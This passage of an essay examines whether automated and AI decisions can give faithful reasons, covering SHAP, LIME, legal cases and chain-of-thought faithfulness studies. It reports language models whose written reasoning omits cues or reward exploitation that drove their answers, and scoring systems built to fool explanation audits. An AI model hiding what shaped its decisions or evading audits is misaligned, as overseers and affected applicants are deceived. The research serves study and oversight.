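Some researchers call an algorithm inscrutable if nobody can independently check its prediction when it is made. An algorithm that forecasts whether a defendant will commit a crime while on bail fits this definition, but face recognition does not, because a person can compare the two photographs.

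Sarid and Ben-Zvi also do not think that an authority can make up for the gap by explaining how developers built and tested the system. They imagine an official who refuses a benefit and, when the applicant asks why, tells him who appointed her, under which law, and how she guards against bias. All of this may be true and useful, but he still doesn't know why she refused him. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that an accurate prediction may justify leaving people without such reasons, but they want authorities to recognise what is lost.

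Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that defenders of equal opacity never thought that brain processes justify anything. In their view, a system without motives can still produce justifying reasons, and the quality of those reasons "and only that" matters. If motivation matters in administrative law, it is the institution's motivation. An official who has to explain a decision reconstructs the institution's reasons and leaves out her own. They add that people's habit of fitting explanations to what they have already done is one of the main reasons the law makes decisions reviewable.

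Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, take a similar position. They compare reviewing an algorithm to hearing an appeal, in which the higher court examines the reasons in the judgment and does not try to find out what moved the trial judge. In their main example, an algorithm places a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. Tom needs to know whether his place is morally defensible, given how urgently he and the others need a transplant and how much each would benefit. Examining the order of the whole queue can help to establish that. If 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health all came before 50 healthy black patients in their twenties, Tom's place among the black patients would be hard to defend.

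Both sides overstate their case. Sarid and Ben-Zvi are right that brain chemistry is irrelevant, but people can also be wrong about their motivating reasons. If the American judges had been asked for their reasons, most of their answers would have been about the law. This psychological opacity supports the first step of the equal-opacity argument better than brain chemistry does, and it weakens the third step of Sarid and Ben-Zvi's argument.

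Slosser and Olsen's "only that" does not fit current law. German authorities must state the grounds that moved them, and the US Supreme Court rejected the explanation for the census question even though the evidence could have supported the question itself. Babic and colleagues also make an exception for a trial judge who took a bribe. The point about institutions is stronger, since the German statute refers to what moved the *authority*. But suppose the welfare office refuses everyone with a system-generated risk score above 70, and the man scores 71. The office can truthfully say that the score moved it, but this tells him as little about his own case as the applicant learned from hearing only how the official was appointed.

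### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, grants that an AI judge might one day write exactly what a good human judge would have written, but still objects to AI judges. He imagines a Martian in a universe governed entirely by physical laws. The Martian knows where every particle is and can predict a judgment word for word. In another universe, a "syntax monster" makes the same prediction from patterns in earlier texts. People in each universe appoint their creature as a judge, and both creatures order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings.

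When Tom asks why, the Martian can truthfully cite only particles and forces, and the monster only regularities in the arrangement of words. Neither answer even attempts to justify the order. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that Tom could reasonably leave with a chuckle and keep his money. He sums up his case against AI judges in three claims:

1. Human decisions can easily rest partly on something normative, such as a rule or a precedent, and often do.
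2. A decision that rests on nothing normative is undesirable.
3. AI decisions rest on nothing normative, because AI works by correlation, so they are undesirable in a way that human decisions need not be.

The monster also prints out legal arguments, but these played no part in its decision. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh had argued that people would have little reason to prefer human judges once machines could write persuasive arguments for their rulings. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that in many cases several outcomes are defensible, or nobody knows which is right, and that the outcome then counts as right partly because of the process that led to it. This point, the best part of his answer, is a more general form of Ms Lind's complaint.

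He replies to the point about human opacity that if human judges also lacked a real rationale, that would discredit human courts without making machine courts any better. He also denies that they lack one, because people reason consciously about rules, and he thinks it doesn't matter that their neurons don't. He deliberately sets a low standard, which a judge who applies a rule mechanically meets. Juries worry him more because they give no reasons, and he admits that he may have to limit his argument to trials without them.

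Most of the argument depends on the claim about how AI works. The monster uses only word patterns because Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that it can do nothing else. He extends the conclusion to real systems because, in his view, they all learn correlations and predict what people would decide. But suppose somebody gives a language model an invented rule that a bank statement is valid only if the bank issued it on a Tuesday. The model can apply this rule to accept a statement issued on a Tuesday, and it will reject the same statement if the rule says Wednesday. The rule affects the outcome, as it does when a clerk applies it without thinking.

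Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer that correlations learned in training still connect the rule to the result. The clerk also learned to follow rules from examples and corrections, so he would have to say what else she does. Perhaps she accepts the rule as binding on her. If that is what matters, his standard is higher than he claims, and nobody can tell from a system's decisions whether it meets the standard. The description of AI as predicting human decisions has also become less accurate, because developers now train language models partly by rewarding results that pass a check, such as a program that runs correctly.

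### Explanation as communication

The sociologist Elena Esposito thinks that the search for the real basis of a decision is a mistake. In *Transparency versus explanation* (2021), she relies on Luhmann, who described explanations as "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity". An official who explains a refusal tells the applicant something new that responds to his question and lets him decide what to ask or do next, without giving him access to her thoughts. Esposito wants machines to do the same. An applicant, an appeal body and an engineer have different questions, so they need different explanations, and none of these has to follow the machine's computation. Luhmann had already separated how a decision is produced from how it is represented, and Esposito extends this separation to a machine that represents its own decisions.

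AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) similarly treats accountability as giving a narrative of how and why an official action came about. When an authority uses complex statistical methods, people may worry that a link is missing between the agreed facts and its action. Reasons can supply that link, although a driver filmed running a red light has little need for them.

Esposito worries that machines used in law will have to explain too much and too precisely, because lawyers need some ambiguity to interpret and contest decisions. An applicant who is told that his bank statement is "not recent" can argue about what "recent" means. If he is told instead that the statement is 122 days old and the system's limit is 90, he may conclude that there is nothing to argue about, even though someone chose that limit.

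Her account is convincing about ordinary conversation, where people rarely want a causal history. But she also wants explanations to give people some control over machines, which is hard to achieve if explanations don't have to reflect what the machine does. In one of her own examples, a medical system rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because it did not account for the intensive care that asthma patients were already receiving. A doctor who might send such a patient home needs to know that the system treats asthma as a good sign. An explanation that left this out would put the patient in danger, even if the doctor found it clear and helpful.

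### Causes, commitments and communications

The parties want different things from a reason. Ms Lind wants to know what caused her eviction, so a stated reason is useful to her only if it helped produce the result. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, like Ebrahimi Afrouzi, also want reasons that played a part in the decision, but require them to be of a kind that could justify it. Peters values reasons as commitments, which must govern the decider's later decisions even if they misdescribe how the first was reached. Esposito treats reasons as communications, which succeed if the recipient can understand and respond to them. Slosser and Olsen, like Babic and colleagues, also focus on what the decider presents to others, but require it to be sound.

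The equal opacity argument is most persuasive if reasons matter as communications, because a machine's letter can be as clear and as easy to check as an official's. It misses Peters's point about commitments, since people can be bad at reporting the past and still keep their word. If reasons matter as accounts of causes, the argument shows that people are unreliable too. Young (2022) reports on research suggesting that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. But human unreliability doesn't settle whether to ask less of machines or do more about people, for instance by removing irrelevant details from the files they read.

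### What a language-model agent could meet

Much of this debate concerns systems that produce a score, sometimes with a second program to explain it. A language-model agent can instead open the applicant's file, look up the rules, write out its reasoning, and draft both the decision and the letter.

Such an agent can already provide reasons as communications. It can tell the man in plain language which document is missing, answer his questions, and set out the case again for an appeal body. Anyone can easily check this by comparing the letter with the file and the rules. For a decision like this, the agent would not even be inscrutable in Sarid and Ben-Zvi's sense. But the same model could write an equally good letter granting the benefit if told to, so the quality of the letter is little evidence of how the model decided.

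Commitment is more difficult, although Peters's claim that explanations have no influence on the system does not fully apply to language models. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for those that follow. If it writes its reasons before the decision, they can affect the decision. They do not automatically affect the next case, because writing a letter does not change the model. For that, the office would have to store earlier letters and make the agent consult them.

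The office could test whether that works by giving the agent many files with a four-month-old bank statement and including, in half of them, an earlier letter that rejected such a statement as out of date. If the agent refuses more often when the letter is included, its stated reasons can guide later decisions. Criticism would still not affect the agent as it affects an official who has to face her colleagues, so the authority would have to make the commitment and answer for any inconsistency. Slosser and Olsen's institutional view fits this arrangement well.

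The evidence about what influences a model's decisions comes from the same method that revealed what influenced the judges. The language model that Eric Posner and Saran tested on the war crimes appeal followed the law, so legal considerations in a file can influence a model's decision. This does not show that the reasons a model writes in a given case are the ones that influenced it, and researchers have found cases where models left out details that changed their answers.

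The agent has one advantage over a judge. Nobody can make Ms Lind's judge decide her case again without having heard her accent, but an office can run an applicant's file a hundred times with a suspicious detail and a hundred times without it. A reliable difference in the outcomes would show that the detail influenced the agent in that case. To run this test, the office has to keep the version of the model that made the decision and all the input it received. It also has to remove from the second set of runs any other details that reveal the same information, such as a place of birth that suggests an accent.

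## Whether the explanations of automated systems match their computations

People refused by an automated system normally receive an explanation, but they don't see the computation. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it matches the process that produced the result. How closely the two can match depends mainly on whether the system applies fixed rules, scores people using patterns learned from past cases, or is a language model.

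### Rules that a program can print

In 1993 the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who travel to see a husband or wife in hospital. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, set out its rules in full. An applicant qualifies only if she meets six conditions:

1. She has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
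2. She has paid at least four of her last five contributions.
3. She is the patient's spouse.
4. She is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. She has less than £3,000 in capital.
6. She lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient only attends appointments.

Suppose a woman of 57 applies to an office that has programmed these rules. The program can check the conditions in order, stop at the first one that fails, and print it as the reason. In her case it stops at her age and her letter gives her age as the reason, so the explanation matches how the program reached the decision.

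The explanation may not match the computation if separate pieces of software do the calculation and write the letter. If the government raises the pension age for women from 60 to 62 and the programmers forget to update the standard letter, a woman of 61 will be refused and told that she is under 60. An accurate letter can also be unhelpful. If the first applicant has £5,000 in savings, the program will refuse her because of her age without checking her savings. She will wait three years, apply again and be refused because of her savings.

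The printed rule also leaves out whatever people did before the program ran. A clerk may have had to decide whether a claimant's three months at her sister's house in Spain made her "absent". The program treats the clerk's answer as a fact, so any dislike of the claimant that influenced the answer will not appear in the letter.

### Dividing the responsibility for a refusal

Developers build a scoring model by giving a program thousands of past cases with their outcomes, and the program adjusts its own settings until its scores predict those outcomes well. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes models that a trained person can read from "black boxes". A logistic regression is readable because it multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A large neural network passes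 the same facts through many layers of calculation, which nobody can follow by looking at the numbers. Banks that use such a network usually rely on a *post-hoc explanation*, an account that a separate method produces after the network has given its output.

Such explanations can be checked when the system is very simple, as in this invented example. A bank's system refuses credit if and only if the applicant earns under €2,500 a month *and* lives in a postcode it rates as high-risk. Ms Brandt earns €2,300 and lives in a high-risk postcode, so the system refuses her.

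*Feature attribution* gives each fact about her a share of the responsibility. A popular version called SHAP uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. The share of factor *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* factors, and *S* is any group of factors that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the system's output when the factors in *S* have the applicant's real values and the rest have those of a baseline applicant. The bracket is the change in output when factor *i* joins *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. The formula gives the average change in output when factor *i* switches from the baseline value to the applicant's, over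 every possible order of switching the factors one at a time.

A refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, and the baseline is someone with neither a low income nor a high-risk postcode. The two factors can be taken in only two orders.

| Order | Change from low income | Change from postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then postcode | 0 | 1 |
| Postcode first, then income | 1 | 0 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

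The bank could therefore tell Ms Brandt that her income and her postcode each contributed half. This is a fair summary of a rule that refuses only applicants with both a low income and a high-risk postcode. But suppose the system refused everyone who had *either* one. Whichever factor came first would produce the refusal and the other would add nothing, so each would again get 1/2. The same numbers fit both rules, but a raise of €200 would get her the credit only under the first.

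The result also depends on the baseline. If most of the bank's customers earn little, its analysts may choose a baseline applicant who earns €1,800 and lives in a safe postcode. Ms Brandt's low income then changes nothing in either order, so her postcode gets all the responsibility. If the baseline were a well-paid applicant from her own street, her income would get all of it. Each calculation is correct for its baseline, but the letter she receives may not mention which one the analysts chose.

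### Surrogates and counterfactuals

Another method builds a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the complicated one. LIME, the best-known program of this type, builds a separate surrogate for each applicant. It makes many altered copies of her file, runs them through the system, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most similar to the original.

Suppose the program varies each income by up to €500 and tries both kinds of postcode. Some of Ms Brandt's copies have incomes above €2,500, so her surrogate will show that income and postcode both matter. Her neighbour Mr Weiss earns €1,200. None of his copies reaches the limit, so only the postcode changes his result, and his surrogate will show it as the only factor. They will get different explanations even though the same rule refused them both. His is accurate for people with similar incomes, but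 wrong for anyone in the postcode who earns above the limit.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Zerilli and colleagues' insurer gave one when it told a customer how much less she would have had to drive at night. Ms Brandt's could read "with a higher income you would have been accepted". This is true, and she can act on it, but it omits the postcode. A program that searches for the smallest or most practical change will usually pick the income, because getting an extra €200 a month is easier than moving to a new flat.

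If Ms Brandt only wants the loan, the explanation about her income may be enough. But someone with the same income who lives one street away, in a safe postcode, got the credit. Górski warns that apparently neutral data can stand in for race or gender. If Ms Brandt's postcode has many residents of one ethnic origin, the explanation is true but leaves out the role of her postcode, which she would need to know about to complain of discrimination.

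In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six popular explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that the methods often gave different answers about which features mattered most to the same decision. The data scientists they questioned generally had no principled way to settle these differences, and many used the method they preferred. Being able to choose a method gives a bank some freedom to look for the explanation that suits it, much as Esser's judge can pick the method of interpretation that leads to the favoured result.

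A dishonest developer can design a system so that LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built scoring systems that relied on race for real people but switched to a harmless feature when the input looked like one of the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations then often failed to show race as the main factor. An auditor who compares the system's decisions about pairs of real applicants would be harder to fool.

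Górski's main objection applies even to accurate explanations. A bank might tell a man that his age of 55 contributed 40% to his rejection, and he would still not know why the bank is allowed to count his age against him. Górski therefore wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification. He is right that neither a percentage nor a counterfactual can supply one. But a bank that writes the justification separately could, like the welfare official with the missing bank statement, give a respectable reason that played no part in the decision. Ms Brandt needs to know both that her postcode counted and why the bank thinks it should.

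### Right outcomes from the wrong rule

Bench-Capon invented his hospital benefit to test whether a neural network could learn such rules from examples. Steging and colleagues repeated his experiment with newer methods. They trained networks on 2,400 fictional applicants, half of them eligible, and the networks then decided about 99% of new cases correctly.

The researchers next tested the networks on applicants who met every condition except possibly the one about pension age. The networks now got only 50 to 53% right, hardly better than chance. They did equally badly on the condition about distance. This was because the ineligible applicants in the training data failed an average of about four conditions, so a network could reject nearly all of them without considering age or distance. Someone who checked only four of the six conditions would decide almost 99% of such cases correctly.

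A 40-year-old who met the other five conditions could therefore easily have received a pensioner's benefit. The networks would also have refused many young people who failed several conditions. A letter telling one of them she was too young would have given a true and sufficient reason for the refusal, although the network had barely learned to use age.

Better examples largely solved the problem. When every ineligible applicant in the training data failed exactly one condition, the simplest network got about 86% of the age and distance tests right, and with 50,000 such applicants it got 97 to 99%. Steging and colleagues trained networks on a real law, Dutch tort law, reduced to ten yes-or-no facts that allow 1,024 different cases. Networks trained on about a third of these cases decided at least 96% of the full set correctly. But they mostly ignored the requirement that the harmful act be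 attributable to the person. When only that requirement was unmet, they still found a duty to pay in 87.5% of cases.

The study is five years old and used small networks, but its method doesn't depend on the technology. The researchers held everything constant except one condition, as Spamann and Klöhn did when they kept the appeal the same and changed the general. They didn't have to look inside the network, but they did have to know the correct rule. No statute specifies who will repay a loan, so nobody could write similar test cases, with correct answers, for a bank's entire scoring model.

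### Planting a cue

Unlike scoring models, language models can write their own explanations. Before answering, many write a *chain of thought*, a text that works through the problem in steps. An office could put this text in the applicant's file, where it would look like a record of the deliberation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and it classified 217 as relying on such texts to explain how a model reaches its answer.

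Researchers usually test that assumption with a planted cue:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again and add a cue that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now switches to C, they count the cue as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

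The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue. The test resembles the experiment with the two generals, except that the same model answers with and without the cue.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this type of test in 2023. In one version, they ordered the answer options in the prompt's sample questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the position and gave detailed arguments for whatever the model had picked. Similarly, the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right had talked about quality.

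Companies later trained *reasoning models* to write much longer chains of thought, which some researchers hoped would be more faithful. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these models in 2025 with six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the cues that had changed its answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so about 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so greater length did not indicate faithfulness. Chen's team also trained models in a setting that rewarded exploiting cues. The models learned to exploit the cues, but their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

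### Newer models and a gap before the final answer

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and more than 41,000 runs. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from about 40% to 90%, and model size explained little of the difference.

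How often models acknowledged a cue also depended on its type. They did so in 79% of cases when the cue came from someone's unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% when it was the professor's opinion, and 36% when it was a claim that the model itself had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. This should concern offices, because their files contain many expert opinions and earlier decisions, which resemble the two cues that models acknowledged less often.

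DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% for faithfulness in Young's study, almost twice the figure that Chen and colleagues had reported. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the company may have updated the model, and that he counted acknowledgements more generously. The counting method can make a large difference. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates of 70%, 74% and 83%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, two of the methods differed by 31 percentage points. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was measured, and comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

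Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the cue, such as "professor". The following table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Faithfulness rate | Cue words in the reasoning | Cue words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 93% | 0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 90% | 1% |
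| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 96% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% | 80% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 60% | 30% |

Across all 12 models, the cue words appeared in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, because he told them to select exactly one answer and did not ask for an explanation, so many of them had little reason to mention the cue there. The finding still matters for applicants, because their decision letters come from the final text, and someone who reads only that text may miss an influence that is explicit in the model's working notes. An authority could reduce this gap by keeping the notes, which it can't do with a judge's thoughts.

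### What silence about a cue proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation involves a vast number of operations, and any readable text has to leave most of them out. When they applied other measures of faithfulness to texts that had failed the cue test, more than half of the texts from some models passed. Models also mentioned the cues much more often when they could generate more text, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

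Their most interesting finding is that a cue can influence an answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. In the builder's case, the vagueness of the customer's complaint did lead to the judge's ruling, but he found it vague because he distrusted her. Similarly, a professor's opinion may lead a model to weigh one step of an argument differently, and that step may then determine the answer.

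Barez and colleagues accept part of this. They set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: its steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They don't expect it to list every internal operation, but a cue that changed the answer is surely a critical cause. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the cue doesn't make the rest of the text a fabrication. The customer's problem, though, is the omission, because she can't contest a distrust that the explanation doesn't mention.

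### Altering the reasoning

The cue test reveals what a text leaves out. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the steps a text does contain affect the answer. The researchers altered a model's chain of thought, for example by paraphrasing it or inserting a mistake, and let the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake, it can't have depended much on that step. The models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied on it less.

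Later research suggests a reason for the variation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. It also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A model that can decide at once whether a bank statement is missing may still write a page of reasoning that doesn't affect its answer. That page may still give the real reasons for the decision, as a judge's opinion can when it is written after an easy case has been decided.

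Sometimes the text of an explanation shows that it doesn't match the model's computation. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then adds up the three sides using the correct length of 13 without mentioning any correction. Following the written steps would give a different answer from the model's, so the model must have obtained the 13 in some other way.

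In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues or altering texts. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X. A model sometimes answered yes to both and argued differently each time, which suggests that a tendency to say yes came before the argument. Reasoning models did this less often than others, but still did it. An authority could test its own system the same way by asking in one run whether a four-month-old bank statement is recent and in another whether it is out of date.

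*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also starts from ordinary requests. It changes details of a request to find out which ones affect the model's response, then compares the results with the model's explanation. This revealed many more cases in which the chain of thought omitted an important part of the decision.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

All of these methods infer the computation from inputs and outputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) instead traces which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, became active during simple tasks and how these features affected one another.

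Anthropic's research summary *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two calculations that a model ran in parallel to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit exactly. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

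Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's theory of how people explain their own judgments. The model gave its explanation after answering, when asked, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer differs as much from the computation.

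Two further examples do concern such reasoning. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote steps that matched its internal calculation, including finding the square root of 64. The researchers then gave it a harder problem, whose last step was to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and hinted that the answer was 4. Like Radin's judge, the model worked backwards from the result. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 because this would give 4, but its text looked like an ordinary calculation.

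Tracing of this kind can confirm that a written step took place more directly than any outside test can. But in 2025 it captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. Researchers needed several hours to understand the computation for a few dozen words, and a benefit file has thousands. The tools can also introduce errors of their own.

### Influences that come from the file

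In most of these tests the cue is in the user's message, but an agent in a welfare office would find much of its information by opening files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the cue's location makes a difference. They asked 15 open-weight models for their views on matters such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. In some runs the user's message contained information about the user's leanings, and in others the model received it from a tool, as if it had looked up a file. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or a browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

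The researchers then took the answers that agreed with the user's preference and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to adapt to it. Merely mentioning the preference didn't count. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it was in the message, and less often when they had to infer it. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Failure to understand the raw material doesn't explain the result, because the 11 models the researchers checked identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time.

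Simple remedies had mixed effects. Instructing models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap between message and tool for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less open about what was in the message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed little.

Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and look for answers that the first model had adapted to the user. Given one adapted and one unadapted answer, it would rank them correctly a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer raised this rate by one or two percentage points when the user's preference was in the message, but did not reliably raise it when the preference came from a tool.

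The percentages should not be applied to a welfare office, since agreeing with a user's politics is different from refusing an applicant because of where she was born. But the pattern is still a concern for such an office. The models' reasoning was least informative when information came through a file and needed interpretation, and a caseworker's remark in an old email, or an address that suggests an applicant's origin, would reach the agent in that way. Running the file through the agent with and without the remark would be a better check than reading the agent's notes.

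### A language model hears the general's appeal

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had written for federal judges. They varied the same two things, the precedent and how sympathetic the general seemed. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and the general's character did not, the reverse of what happened with the judges.

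Posner and Saran (2025) then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they edited, they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to take sympathy into account. It discussed the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary infers that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but the failure of a few prompts can't establish that. The cause might equally be the model's training, which a company can change without changing the architecture.

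*I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) quotes Posner and Saran's argument that judges can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad outcome, and that GPT-4o decided much as students had. Posner and Saran conclude that the model must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better than professionals. This gives the judges a lot of credit. Sympathy may be a good reason to soften a harsh rule, but a general's regret has no bearing on whether he aided a crime, and none of the judges defended their votes on that ground. Experience may well make judges better overall without making this tendency a good one.

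A follow-up to the first experiment had similar results. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described the test. Judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

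The war crimes experiment is better evidence about how the model decides than any opinion it could write. Changing the precedent changed the model's rulings, while changing the general's character had no such effect. An authority worried that irrelevant sympathy might influence rulings could be somewhat reassured, at least about that model and that kind of case.

The experiment provides less evidence about the model's reasons. Posner said in the lecture that AI systems produce plausible legal arguments, but that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". A model could follow the precedent because it treats the two cases as alike, or because it tends to side with whichever party has the more recent decision in its favour. It would make the same rulings here either way, and could write the same polished opinion. Steging and colleagues' networks also agreed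 with the law in about 99% of cases while neglecting two of its six conditions.

The choice matters because neither precedent settled the general's appeal. A good lawyer might have followed either one or neither, so strong agreement with precedent doesn't by itself show good legal judgement.

Researchers could test the reasons one at a time. If the model's opinion relies on the similarity between the general and the officer in the prosecution's precedent, they could change the precedent so that the officer, like the general, is not in the killers' army, and then make him a supplier of fuel instead of a commander. Each change makes the cases more alike, so the ruling should follow the precedent more closely. Researchers could also change the precedent's date, which the opinion never gives as a reason, and see whether the ruling changes.

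## What the law requires when a decision is automated

People refused by an automated system usually can't run it again with one detail changed, as researchers can, so they depend on what the law makes a bank or an authority tell them. A rule can require an account of how the system produced the result, a justification of that result, or both. Legislators have seldom made clear which they mean, so courts have had to interpret phrases such as "the logic involved".

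### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. She relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The agency sent her a score and told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. This information suggested that her credit was very good, even though she had been rated as not creditworthy. The agency considered anything further a trade secret.

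A court in Vienna had to enforce an order that an agency give a woman better information about how it had scored her, but the court did not know how much information to require. Its expert thought she needed the formula and the value the agency had assigned to each fact about her, along with a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the formula and values. The court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

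In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a woman assessed by a credit agency was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The agency had sent her a more favourable assessment than the real one, and it also had to explain how it had reached the real one.

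The duty is to describe how the decision was made, in terms a layperson can follow. The GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, and the CJEU reasoned that they cannot do so properly unless they understand the reasons that led to the result. Suppose the agency had found an unpaid bill that its system never counted. The bill might justify the refusal, but citing it would not explain what the system did.

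The judgment does not require the agency to argue that its criteria are fair. The EU's data protection authorities go a little further in their non-binding guidelines. As Górski quotes them, they ask companies to justify using each category of data by explaining why they consider it pertinent.

The CJEU may have weakened its ruling by accepting that it might be enough to tell an applicant how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank that refused Ms Brandt because of her income and postcode together might then tell her only about her income. But the judgment also requires that applicants be able to understand which of their data the company used, so the bank should not be able to leave out her postcode.

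The Vienna court also worried that a right to information is useless if companies can send false information. The CJEU dealt with this only indirectly. A company that considers the information secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access to trade secrets was incompatible with this rule. A judge or an official can therefore compare the explanation with the calculation, but only after the applicant has started a dispute. The phone customer had an obvious reason to start one because the agency's information contradicted the refusal, but someone who receives a plausible but false explanation has no such reason.

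### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. Banks and credit agencies could once use the word "solely" to avoid these rules. The bank could say that one of its employees had made the decision and that it did not know how the agency had calculated the applicant's credit score. The agency could say that it had calculated the score but had not refused anyone credit.

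The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if, in the words Górski quotes, the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

The bank's letter presented the refusal as the bank's own, but the judges asked which step had settled the outcome. Their test therefore depends on how the decision was made. A bank's assurance that its staff consider each application individually is weak evidence of this, and its record of lending to people with low scores would be much better evidence.

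### New rights for borrowers

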